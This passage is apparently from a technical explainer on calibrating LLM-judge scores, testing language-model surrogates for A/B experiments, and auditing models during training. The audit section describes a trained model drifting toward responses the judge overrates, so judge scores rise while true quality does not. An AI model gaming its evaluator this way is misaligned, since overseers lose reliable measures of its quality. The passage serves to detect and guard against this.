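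The curve that maps judge scores to corrected scores never falls, so it can correct a model's average but can't fix an individual reversal by switching the order of two responses. Landesberg and Narayan got most of their improvement in ranking by also using response length, which allows two responses with the same judge score to receive different corrected scores. For a description judge, a natural addition would be whether the description covers the point at issue, though they didn't test this.

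The results also depend on GPT-5's judgments as ground truth, so they show that a cheap judge can be corrected to match an expensive one, but not that either agrees with human judgments.

### A test that can reject a surrogate

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, study a more ambitious substitution, in which a language model predicts how people would behave in an experiment. They assume that the prediction captures everything about the treatment that affects people's behaviour (Prentice's condition), and that the relationship between predictions and behaviour stays the same in the new experiment.

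To apply their test of the first assumption, a developer fits a correction to some of the human data from past experiments and applies it to the rest. In each treatment group, the average difference between the human outcome and the corrected prediction should be zero. A difference of more than about two standard errors is evidence against the surrogate or the form of the correction.

One test of this used 417 Upworthy headline experiments in which only one of the two headlines was a question. Question headlines lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and the averaged predictions showed a drop of 0.045 percentage points, or 39% of the real effect.

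| Correction | Estimated drop in clicks (percentage points) | Held-out error, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.056 | 3.8 |
| Random forest | 0.079 | 1.6 |
| Boosted trees | 0.072 | 1.4 |

The test rejects the straight-line correction but not the two more flexible ones. The flexible corrections recovered only 62% to 68% of the effect, and the data were too noisy to show whether the remaining gap was real. Persson and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that flexible correction closes the gap.

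The Upworthy application pooled both kinds of headline when calculating the held-out error. For ranking, the difference in error between the groups matters more. If a correction is too high for one model and too low for the other, the pooled error can be zero even though the models are ranked in the wrong order. A developer comparing models should test whether the average error differs between them.

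Random variation in predictions makes effects look smaller, and averaging repeated predictions reduces it. In one deliberately noisy simulation with a true effect of 0.30, the estimate was about 0.02 with a single prediction per person and 0.28 with 200. Averaging repeated scores from a judge that sees only a caption would also reduce noise, but it can't recover a colour that the caption omits.

Passing the test on old treatments doesn't show that the surrogate will work for new ones. In another simulation, the correction came from two treatments that affected people only through what the surrogate measured. A third treatment also affected them directly, and the estimate missed its true effect of 0.72 by 0.14. No test on the first two treatments could have revealed this error. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a general-audience summary of the research, points out that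 the assumptions are weakest for the most novel treatments, where skipping the experiment would save the most.

### Repeating the audit during training

An audit of the starting model's responses covers only the mistakes that model makes. Each round of training can change what the model mentions, and the description judge's old reversal rate then no longer applies. The audit therefore needs fresh responses from the current model, drawn at random at several points in training. After release, random audits serve the same purpose.

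The judge and describer can change too. Spotify warns that providers update their models, so a correction that works today may be wrong in six months. Rescoring a fixed set of old responses with known true scores can detect this. If the judge's scores for those responses change, the judge or the describer has changed. If those scores stay the same but the judge's errors grow on fresh responses, the trained model has probably shifted toward responses that the judge scores inaccurately.

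For example, suppose the average description score rises from 3.2 to 3.8 between two checkpoints, while the average true score in the audit rises only from 3.1 to 3.2. Most of the gain is then not real. If the true score falls to 3.0 at the next checkpoint, that is a reason to stop training and return to the previous one, provided that the fall is larger than the audit's margin of error. With a standard deviation of 1 point and 200 responses per checkpoint, the margin on the difference is about 0.2, so this fall is borderline. Using the same questions at both checkpoints usually narrows the margin.

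According to Persson and colleagues, the best size for such a sample minimises the cost of the labels plus the expected loss from a wrong decision. This size grows with the number of people a mistake would affect and with how much the new model differs from those already audited.
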